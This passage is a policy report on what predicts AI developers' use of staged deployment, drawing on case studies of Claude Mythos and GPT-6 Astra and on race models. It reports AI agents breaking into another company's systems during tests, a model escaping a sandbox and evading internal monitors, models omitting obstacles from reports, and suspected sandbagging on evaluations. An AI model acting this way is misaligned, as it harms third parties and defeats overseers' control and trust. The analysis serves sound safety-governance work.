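# What predicts whether AI developers adopt staged deployment

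## What staged deployment is and what counts as adopting it

Staged deployment means releasing an AI model in steps. The developer gives a powerful model to a small group first, watches how they use it and whether the safeguards hold, and expands access only when the evidence looks good enough. The alternative is to release the model to every customer on the same day. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers all face this choice, and the same company can choose differently for different models. The question for this report is which facts about a company and its surroundings predict its choice.

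Developers mostly decide for themselves whether to stage a deployment. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, found that most AI risk management remains voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into law. Staging is optional even in the European Union. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists "staging the access to the model" as an example of a safety measure, alongside filters and training a model to refuse. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as voluntary, and according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a company can also show by other methods that it complies with the law. Developers therefore stage a deployment mostly when they want to or when others put enough pressure on them, so anyone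 hoping to rely on staging for the next dangerous model needs to know what leads developers to adopt it.

### Neighbouring terms

Staged release is an older idea than staged deployment. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest. Each size was a separate model that remained available after its release. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety practices, notes in *Staged release* that people now use the term more loosely, for models that customers access through the developer's servers. It can mean releasing a weaker version first, starting with a few users, or launching with some functions switched off. Staged deployment is stricter because each expansion has to wait for evidence from the previous step.

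Trusted access means giving a model, or its riskier functions, only to vetted users such as security teams. It can be a stage before wider release, but it can also be permanent. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) describes a case that looks permanent and involves no staging. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to everyone and, on the same day, Claude Mythos 5.2 to verified organisations. The two are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology.

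With open weights, the developer publishes the model's parameters for anyone to download. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to capability, says that a developer who releases a frontier model under structured access can still monitor, throttle, patch or retire it, or revoke access. The developer can do none of this to a copy that someone has downloaded. A developer can move towards open weights in stages, but it cannot undo the release of the weights.

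Pre-release testing alone is not staged deployment, because a company can test a model for months and then release it to everybody at once. Nor is a training pause, which halts the making of a model but doesn't restrict access to one. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company stopped certain frontier training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 after agents in one of its cyber evaluations had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Within weeks of the pause, OpenAI also delayed parts of the release of a new model, GPT-6 Astra, and only this delay relates to staging.

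### One model, step by step

Astra is a useful example because OpenAI documented much of what it did. In a frontier safety framework, a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when they appear. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework, and Astra was the first model it rated Critical for cybersecurity under that framework. Given the right tools and access, a model at that level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

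Internal deployment came first, and this is when the developer learns what the model can do. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have leaked into the training data, OpenAI built a second set from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and while working on it the model found and used two that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser, and it escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host machine. At this stage the company can still reverse almost everything by retraining or shelving the model. The exception is damage that the model does from inside the company, which the Hugging Face break-in shows is a real risk. In a test that OpenAI modelled on that incident, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, running without production safeguards, targeted the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of trials, while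 Astra did so in none.

Outside testers come next, to show whether the safeguards hold against people who did not design them. OpenAI reported both internal and external red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards. On the company's own set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra itself did not refuse about one in twelve, though separate classifiers provide another safeguard. Charnock, Tlaie and O'Brien (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, observe that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information about it and little time, which may limit how much reassurance their tests can provide. This stage is easy to undo, since the developer has only a handful of accounts to close.

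Vetted partners use the model for real work rather than tests. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Astra went first to a limited set of organisations in a programme called Daybreak Access. OpenAI kept the most advanced cyber functions for a smaller group of testers, and a second programme, Daybreak Blue, was to follow. Partners find out where the safeguards interfere with legitimate defence, and OpenAI had warned that the safeguards would interfere more at launch than it ultimately intended. The developer knows who each partner is and can revoke any partner's access, but it cannot recover an exploit that a partner has already obtained.

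The next stage, in principle, is to give access to some paying customers, perhaps with usage caps or with functions missing. These customers try things that partners under contract would not. The developer can still restrict usage or patch the model, but it can no longer withdraw it without the public noticing. Astra hardly had this stage. OpenAI said that subscribers to ChatGPT's paid plans and outside programmers would get the model "in the coming days", and even this short wait annoyed people enough that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*.

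Rare kinds of misuse become visible at general release, when a model is open to any paying customer or to the public, because many more people are trying to misuse it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company has broadly deployed. OpenAI runs Astra on machines it controls, so it could in principle withdraw the model at any time, but by then customers will have built on it and competitors may have trained on its outputs.

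Evidence clearly decided when this sequence began, since OpenAI held the model back until it judged the safeguards sufficient. The case that evidence decided the later steps is weaker. *Path to Astra* gives a timetable for extending access to paying customers ("in the coming days") but sets no result that the first organisations had to produce beforehand.

### Promise, restriction, evidence

A strict count of staged launches distinguishes between a published promise, a restriction that the developer imposed, and a restriction whose removal depended on evidence. A launch announcement alone is not enough to count a launch as staged.

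*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a typical promise from an earlier version of Anthropic's scaling policy. Anthropic could deploy a model if it was far enough below the policy's capability thresholds (levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards), or if it had passed a threshold and the required safeguards were in place. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision and then informed the board. This is a serious commitment, but it describes a single check before deployment and no steps afterward. Promises also differ widely between companies, and a company can rewrite its policy before it ever restricts what the company does.

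A restriction is harder to fake than a promise, because customers notice when they cannot get the model. Anthropic began using its Claude Mythos model inside the company on 24 February 2026, gave a limited number of outside partners access through a programme called Project Glasswing, and four months later had still not released it to the public.

The canary rollout, a software engineering technique, illustrates the link to evidence fairly exactly. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes operators sending gradually more traffic to a new version, with acceptance criteria and stopping conditions set in advance. They return to the old version if certain signals appear, such as a data leak alert or an abnormal pattern in the tools the system calls. The EU code describes the same idea more loosely as "gradually expanding access based on post-market monitoring".

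A developer has adopted staged deployment when it restricts access for safety reasons and ties wider access to evidence. Neither a promise to do this nor a restriction alone is enough. GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned update to Astra, does not qualify. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held it back in September because it was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope, and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Evidence about safety stopped the release, but OpenAI was deciding whether to release the model at all, and did not use one group's experience with GPT-6.1 to decide whether to give the next group access.

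Outsiders often cannot check the last part of the strict definition. Bengio and colleagues note that policymakers have little access to information about how developers test and monitor their models. A company might wait for good results but never publish them, in which case an observer would score it too low. Or it might set the expansion date in advance and later claim that the results justified it. The best outside evidence is a criterion published before the stage began, or an expansion delayed because of bad results. A rollout that always proceeds on schedule is very weak evidence either way.

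### Hard cases

A developer that is short of chips may let customers in slowly, with a waiting list and weekly expansions, which can look exactly like staged deployment from outside. If it would give everyone access as soon as it had enough chips, this is not adoption, however much it learns along the way. Mixed motives are harder to classify, and a company that is short of chips has some reason to talk about safety instead. Such a rollout should probably count as staged deployment only if some part of the restriction would remain once the developer had plenty of chips.

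Early access sold as a premium fails the test for a similar reason. Access depends on payment, whereas a safety restriction must sometimes exclude people who are willing to pay. Mythos 5.2 passes this part of the test because it costs the same as Fable 5.2 and users must be verified to get access. Astra's step from Daybreak organisations to paid ChatGPT plans does not pass, because people can subscribe without being vetted.

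Legal requirements can produce a rollout that closely resembles staged deployment. Privacy rules have delayed AI launches in Europe, and Apple faced a similar delay in China. Apple released its Apple Intelligence features in the United States in autumn 2024, but *Apple AI tools come to China after two-year delay* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that a trial in China began only on 4 November 2026, for developers, with the public to follow in December. The plan was to start with a narrow group and widen access later, but Apple had been waiting for regulatory approval, and an analyst attributed the delay to compliance costs. A government can also ask for a restriction on security grounds. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the administration's request,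 and that Altman told staff the government would be approving access customer by customer. This case should be recorded as a restriction, because access was actually limited and the reason was safety, but it is much weaker evidence of what OpenAI would choose on its own.

The hardest case to classify is a model that is withheld from the public but used throughout the company. Outside access alone is a misleading measure of caution here. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that testing before public release suits products such as cars and toys, where the main danger is to the consumer, but that a powerful model can do harm before it has any consumers. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) add in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that companies disclose far less about internal deployment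 than about external release, and that some researchers suspect formal rules for it are largely absent. Withholding a model from the public therefore counts only as a restriction on release. The company has also staged internal deployment, the first step, if it limits internal use until tests come back, but not if it gives every employee the model on day one.

### Is staging worth doing?

Stein-Perlman worries about AI but is lukewarm about staging. When he wrote, few releases advanced the frontier by much, and he saw little need to smooth out small jumps. He also thought staging almost unnecessary for a company that is good at drawing out a model's dangerous abilities in testing, leaving a safety margin, hardening the model against jailbreaks, and monitoring use. But he doubted that any company did all of this well, and where testing and monitoring are poor, a narrow first release catches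 what they miss. He tentatively asked developers to launch frontier models without fine-tuning (letting customers retrain the model) or powerful scaffolding (software that lets it act through tools over many steps). Alternatively, they could give fuller access only to trusted users, or to few enough users to watch closely.

His argument depends on conditions that have since changed. He expected staging to matter more once smallish advances could enable catastrophic misuse, and OpenAI's own assessment of Astra suggests that this point has come or is close, at least for cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues also report that reliable testing before deployment has become harder, partly because models more often distinguish a test from real use. By his reasoning, both changes make staging more valuable. His reasoning also implies that staging helps most at companies that test badly, but those companies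 are less likely to notice that they have a model worth staging.

*Beware delaying public deployment*, by a writer at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, raises a different objection. When a company uses a model internally to build a stronger successor, the model's goals shape the successor's. If a misaligned system has already automated the research, a check just before public release comes too late. The paper argues that delay also leaves the public and most of government behind on what the company has built, concentrates power among the few people with access, and denies outsiders models that could help with safety research or coordination. The writer tentatively recommends not delaying public deployment without also slowing development and internal deployment. On this view, Anthropic should probably have released Mythos soon after training it.

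The writer concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the near term, and that public access lets competitors speed up their own research, which may be the largest drawback of releasing early. But the writer sees little merit in limited partner access, which they think misses most of the benefits of a public release. *Proposal: The Glasswing Standard*, a forum post, disagrees about Mythos, arguing that restricted access gave early notice of a measurable jump in cyber capability and built awareness of the danger.

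Much of this disagreement depends on where people expect the harm to start. Holding back accounts helps if the main danger is a criminal with an account, but it does nothing about a dangerous model already at work inside the company, and may keep outsiders from noticing it. The AI Futures objection is therefore strongest against staging that covers only external release. It is much weaker against a developer that also requires evidence before internal use, and OpenAI's summer pause partly addressed it by slowing training as well as release.

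### Predictors and causes

Why companies stage releases is a separate question from whether staging is wise, and answering it requires distinguishing predictors from causes. A predictor of adoption is a condition that exists before the release decision and helps an observer guess the decision correctly. A cause is a condition that would alter the decision if it were changed. Suppose every developer with a large safety team stages its riskiest releases, and every developer without one releases to all customers at once. Team size would then be an excellent predictor. But it might not be a cause, because founders who fear a catastrophe might both hire large safety teams and insist on cautious launches. In that case, a careless founder who hired fifty safety researchers would still release to everyone at once, and a regulation requiring large safety teams would not lead such founders to stage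 their releases.

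## The danger of the model as the first explanation

The simplest explanation is how dangerous the model is. On this hypothesis, developers stage the release of models that could do serious damage and release other models to everyone from the start. The founders, board and investors would make little difference, so a careless founder and a fearful one would release the same dangerous model in the same way.

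If a model's danger explains whether its developer stages deployment, restrictions should tighten as measured capability rises, and rivals with equally capable models should restrict them about equally. A company should also release its models differently as their capabilities change. Comparing two launches by the same company a few months apart is probably the best test available, because its models can change a great deal in that time while its founders, legal form and investors stay mostly the same.

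### Thresholds as triggers

A capability threshold turns the hypothesis into a rule that a company can follow. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, well before any model came near the levels it describes. For cybersecurity, the framework has a High level and a Critical level above it. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without help, or can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

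OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in cybersecurity on this scale in only about seven months. The company first treated a model as High in February 2026. In March, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) described the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for that level. OpenAI still rated GPT-5.6 High, and then Astra reached Critical on 1 September.

Under the framework, a Critical model needs stronger safeguards during development and before release. As OpenAI describes the rule, it does not require the company to start with a small group of users. But limiting access is one way to keep the risk down while nobody knows how well the safeguards work, so a threshold makes staged deployment more likely.

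### Claude Mythos, February to June

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave that date in October in a reply on X to a critic from the advocacy group Encode AI (Constantin, 2026, *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top*).

On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. Fortune (2026) named Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the partners, which could use Claude Mythos Preview for defensive security work. About 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic said it did not plan to make the preview generally available.

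Anthropic's stated reason for limiting the release of Mythos Preview was the danger of the model. The company said that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Begins Project Glasswing to Hunt Software Flaws With AI* reports the company's view that the abilities that help defenders fix such flaws could also make attacks more frequent. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) summarised the argument by saying that a broad release would probably end in a cybersecurity nightmare. The choice of partners fits this reason, since many of them write the software that attackers would target.

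A comparison within Anthropic supports the same conclusion. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Mythos Preview broadly outperformed Claude Opus 4.6, which was two months old at the time. So in February Anthropic had two strong models, and it put the weaker one on general sale and held back the stronger one. Anthropic's leadership and legal form can hardly explain the difference, because they were the same for both.

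A shortage of computing power might explain the restriction, though. ABI Research's *Anthropic Announces Limited Access Alliance, Project Glasswing* gives both Anthropic's limited computing power and the risk of catastrophe as reasons for it. Yet Anthropic committed US$100 million in usage credits to the partners, which would be odd if it were desperately short of computing power. Still, about fifty organisations need far less computing power than the public, so a shortage may have made the restriction easier to accept.

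Mythos-class models became generally available in June. Amodei says that Anthropic waited until it had stronger cyber safeguards, and that it probably lost much of its lead over competitors by doing so. If so, this was staged deployment in the strict sense. The restriction itself is well documented, but the claim that it was tied to evidence rests largely on Amodei's word, which he gave four months later while defending the company's record.

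### GPT-6 Astra, August to September

Events moved faster at OpenAI. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded from a few days of internal evaluations and some expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It announced this the next day, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) first reported the news. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. It also extended automatic monitoring to everything the model did as an agent, and said it would work with government agencies and AI safety organisations to test the model.

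OpenAI slowed Astra while still unsure whether the model was Critical. A company looking for reasons to ship quickly would probably have waited for proof. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public example of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. Anthropic had restricted Mythos over the same concerns in April, so the claim can only be right about slowing a model's development.

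On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical. It declined to say when the broadly available version would come, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The rollout began two days later, with the Daybreak organisations first and paying customers to follow within days. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the model would help early users with defensive tasks, such as reviewing code for security, but would not create exploits. OpenAI promised to let trusted users do more complex work later. It set the model to refuse a wider range of cyber requests from accounts it judged higher risk.

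The Critical rating itself barely delayed the launch. The delay came in the 25 days before the rating, while OpenAI strengthened and tested its safeguards. OpenAI began holding the model back because of its measured capability, and stopped because it judged its safeguards sufficient.

OpenAI also changed its internal practices because of Astra. It says that it encrypted the saved copies of the model, isolated the work more strictly and introduced an alignment evaluation, which tests whether the model does what its developers and users intend and could block internal use. Internal deployment then follows the same logic as release, since employees get the model only after a test.

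Astra's release is harder to compare with that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 was less capable at hacking and had a lower rating, but OpenAI released it first to a small group of partners because the Trump administration had asked for that. OpenAI limited initial access to GPT-5.6 about as strictly as it did to Astra, which its own measurements of the models' danger cannot explain.

### Incidents as triggers

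The Hugging Face break-in happened in July 2026, between the two launches. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI learned of it a week later. GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, which OpenAI has not named and has since deactivated, took part in the break-in, but Astra did not.

After the two-week training pause that followed, OpenAI kept some larger runs of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) on hold, and restarted the biggest on 28 August. It also installed monitoring that alerts its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and automatically pauses the activity if they cannot resolve the alert in that time.

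*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes problems at both Anthropic and OpenAI. In one of two incidents reported in late July, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic said the model continued to believe it was in a simulation even after encountering evidence that it was connected to the live internet. The company paused training of unreleased models for several weeks and cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters.

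The pauses show what kind of danger gets a company to act. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when asked, while an incident reveals what it does without being asked and how well the company was monitoring it. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, below the top threshold of Critical, before the model attacked another company. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. If so, the danger came at least as much from the test conditions as from the model's capability.

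Two rivals with similar incidents responded in similar ways within weeks of each other, as the hypothesis predicts, but both were also under other pressures to respond that way. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to help build a mechanism for slowing development if necessary. Both companies endorsed the letter, and some people in the industry thought the pauses were a direct result of it. Nolan adds that both companies were reportedly preparing to go public and seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety. These explanations could all be partly true, and the order of events is not enough to distinguish between them.

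The pauses also followed no rule that an outsider could have used to predict their length. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, called them a good first step but asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing" in place of ad hoc decisions. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, was more positive. She argues in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that pacing does not mean a fixed delay, and that developers should give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety bars. Her version fits the hypothesis better because the length of the delay would depend on the state of the model, but it also leaves the developer to decide which safety bars are reasonable.

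The summer's incidents seem to have affected a later release as well. After the break-in, OpenAI raised its alignment thresholds for training. In late September it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model had trouble staying in scope. The other reason, according to Bloomberg, was how the model reported its work to users. Neither reason concerns hacking ability. OpenAI had good reason to care about scope after its agents left a test and entered someone else's systems, and it might plausibly have released the same model a year earlier. It did put the lighter GPT-6.1 Sol on sale, so the hold applied to one model and not to the whole generation.

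The hypothesis covers this case only if "danger" includes a model's tendency to misbehave as well as its capabilities. This extension is sensible, but tendencies are harder to measure, and OpenAI published no threshold for GPT-6.1 Astra comparable to the two conditions for Critical cyber capability.

### GPT-6.2 Astra in November

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, together with a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Subscribers to ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans had access from the first day, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). Unlike the release of GPT-6 Astra, this one did not begin with a period of access for vetted organisations only.

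GPT-6.2 Astra was more dangerous than GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's own tests. Both GPT-6.2 models reached Critical in cybersecurity. On a set of browser flaws disclosed between June and August, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. It was also the first model OpenAI had released publicly with a High rating for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to help build better AI systems. If developers restrict access according to capability, GPT-6.2 Astra's initial release should have been at least as limited as its predecessor's.

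OpenAI restricted the model's functions instead. It tightened the default limits on risky cyber requests, and admitted that this hinders some legitimate research and makes the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. According to the system card, quoted at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by Zvi Mowshowitz (who blogs as thezvi), OpenAI planned to offer a version with fewer cyber refusals only to a smaller group with separate approval, called Daybreak Red. OpenAI thus used trusted access, releasing the model to everyone at once but withholding its most dangerous functions from almost all users.

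A defender of the hypothesis could reply that the relevant risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are working. On that view, GPT-6.2 Astra didn't need to start with a narrow release because its safeguards were stricter and because OpenAI had already watched customers use GPT-6 Astra for ten weeks. I find the second reason fairly persuasive in principle, since one model's public record can serve as a trial for the next.

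The safeguards are the weaker part of the reply. In early tests, the GPT-6.2 models resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI adjusted the models' refusal limits in response. The GPT-6.2 models were also more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra two months earlier partly for a similar fault. The fault may well have been worse in GPT-6.1, but OpenAI has not published a standard, so outsiders can't tell how much of it the company is willing to accept.

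### Who measures the danger

In each of these cases the developer did much of the measuring and made the final judgement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes outside evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, but OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical and decided that Astra met it.

The wording leaves much to judgement, including how many systems count as "many" and how well defended a "hardened" one must be. When the security firm Irregular tested GPT-6.2 Astra, the model found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used systems, but no model broke into a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges went unsolved. OpenAI still rated the model Critical, though a company that wanted to avoid the rating could have pointed to the unsolved challenges.

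Different testers also got different results on the same model. OpenAI's own figures show that GPT-6.2 Astra is much better at hacking than GPT-6 Astra, while Irregular's, as thezvi reads them, show no improvement. In biology, OpenAI's high-level tests came out slightly worse than before, but an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large gains. Thezvi suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and did less than its best. This is a guess, although OpenAI did report that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. If a model can lower its own score, a release rule based on scores will sometimes let through models it should stop.

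A developer also chooses which dangers have thresholds. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Astra sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks when testers told it to. Axios reported that OpenAI described this decline in monitorability as serious. OpenAI still released the model, with extra monitoring, relying partly on other tests in which Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. The possibility of a Critical cyber rating had delayed the launch for weeks, but monitorability had no such rating, and there is no sign that it caused a separate delay.

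Still, the danger of the model predicted timing well through 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI both began holding models back over cyber risk in the year when their models became able to find and exploit unknown flaws in major software, and both had sold weaker models without comparable precautions. The founders had not changed, so their character would not easily explain the shift.

The danger of the model is less useful for explaining what form a restriction takes and how long it lasts. Mythos-class models spent about two months with outside partners before general release, while Astra was due to reach paying customers within days of its first partners, though both developers described models that could find unknown flaws in well-defended browsers and operating systems. Astra may have had better safeguards, and defenders had had five months since April to repair the flaws Mythos found. The danger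 of releasing a model also depends on what attackers can already get elsewhere, and by October Anthropic was saying that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at cyber exploits. A developer that reasons this way will hold a model back for less time as its rivals catch up, even if the model itself is as dangerous as before.

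## Commercial incentives to wait or to release

A rival's progress also changes how much a developer loses by delaying a release. The developer misses out on sales while it waits, and a competitor may launch something just as good in the meantime. The commercial hypothesis is that developers stage a release when waiting costs them little, and shorten or skip the stages when it costs them a lot. If so, a company with a comfortable lead should wait longer than one that is behind, and a rival's launch should bring a release forward even if nobody has learned anything new about the model's safety.

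### Why a developer might wait too little

Most customers cannot pay for a model while it is in restricted access, and some will sign with a competitor and stay. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that training pauses could delay revenue and leave the company behind its competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*.

Much of the harm from a bad release falls on people other than the developer. If criminals use a model to shut down hospitals, then patients, hospitals and insurers bear most of the damage. The developer may lose customers and face lawsuits, but it can't lose more than it owns. It bears nearly the whole cost of waiting and gets only part of the benefit, so if it cares only about profit, it will wait less than society would want, even if nobody at the company is reckless or wrong about the risk.

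Suppose, with invented numbers throughout, that six weeks of restricted access cut the chance of a $50 billion disaster by two percentage points. The expected benefit to society is $1 billion. The delay costs the developer $50 million a week, or $300 million in total, so it is worthwhile for society. But if the developer would bear only 10% of the damage, its expected benefit is $100 million, and it loses $200 million by waiting. It would have to bear 30% to break even. Customers also go without the model for six weeks, but the delay is still worthwhile for society unless their loss exceeds $700 million.

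Changing any of these quantities can change the decision. Liability law and reputation can raise the developer's share of the harm. A lead over rivals lowers the weekly cost of delay. At $15 million a week, the same developer would wait the full six weeks, because the delay would cost $90 million and save $100 million. Staged deployment is also cheaper than withholding a model, since the first users can pay. If vetted partners replaced half of the lost revenue, the developer would need to bear only 15% of the harm for the delay to be worthwhile.

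The same reasoning also predicts that some developers will stage their releases, but too briefly. The early weeks of restricted access probably reveal the worst problems. Suppose the first week removes slightly more than one of the two percentage points. That week saves the developer just over $50 million and costs it $50 million, so it waits a week and then releases. Waiting the other five weeks would have cost the developer $250 million and saved society nearly $500 million, but the developer would have kept less than $50 million of that saving. GPT-6 Astra's few days with vetted organisations are consistent with this pattern, but also with a company that trusted its safeguards.

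### When rivals make the same calculation

The example treats competition as a fixed cost per week, but competitors also decide how long to wait. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of several teams racing to create the first very powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

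A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en). If that number is above 1, they choose complete safety. More teams therefore means less safety, because each team is less likely to be the one whose precautions matter.

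With µ set to 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know about capabilities than when they don't. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak. When every team's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, e, so a closer race is more dangerous. At lower enmity, making all capabilities public can still be safer than each team knowing only its own, as the table shows for e = 0.5.

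More teams mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capability and µ is high, so that skill counts for much more than corner-cutting. Extra teams then reduce the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against more opponents. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

For staged deployment, µ is roughly how far apart the companies' models are compared with the time a restricted stage takes. A six-week stage matters little if the leader is two years ahead. Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests a low µ and strong pressure to hurry. But the formal model has one winner and one decision, while real developers sell competing products at the same time and release new models several times a year. A company that loses six weeks can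 recover, so the formal model probably exaggerates the pressure on any single launch.

A later paper, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, is less pessimistic about the effects of information. It found that states racing for a dangerous military technology compete less when they learn that they are far apart and more when they learn that they are close. Information can also keep a state from cutting corners in the mistaken belief that it is behind.

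Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, get almost the opposite of the 2013 result by letting two firms adjust their speed continuously. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible once the more capable of their AI models gets ahead of it. Racing is the only equilibrium of the kind they mainly study when the risk is low, and holding back is the only one when it is high. At intermediate risk, the firms may do either, depending on what each expects of the other. In this model, secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a big lead before its rival sees it and responds.

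This result means that a profit-seeking firm slows down when a disaster threatens enough of its own future profits, even if it ignores everyone else's losses. It also suggests that long internal stages can be a problem, because a developer that uses a powerful model in secret for months may make its rivals less willing to wait. Announcing the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April, would reduce this problem.

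AI companies may hurry because they want the prize for being first, or because some of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on others. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates these two forces in a model of companies choosing how much computing power to spend on research while AI takes over AI development. In the model, three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, and a common rule would stretch it to 69 months. The prize explains about 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule if racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and 44% if the chance is 25%. These shares are averages over the two orders in which the forces can be removed.

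These percentages are only illustrative. Gan took several inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on research. The model therefore attributes to the prize any speed that the other forces can't explain. It also covers research speed, not access to finished models. Still, if the prize matters this much, making developers pay for more of the harm won't be enough on its own, because they would still lose a lot by waiting. Gan also finds that restraint by one company achieves much less than a rule for all of them, since its rivals slow down only partly.

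In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and they also responded to what their opponent had just done. Company boards may not behave like participants in a game, but the result fits the prediction that companies that are behind will make less use of staged deployment.

### Google, OpenAI and Anthropic under pressure

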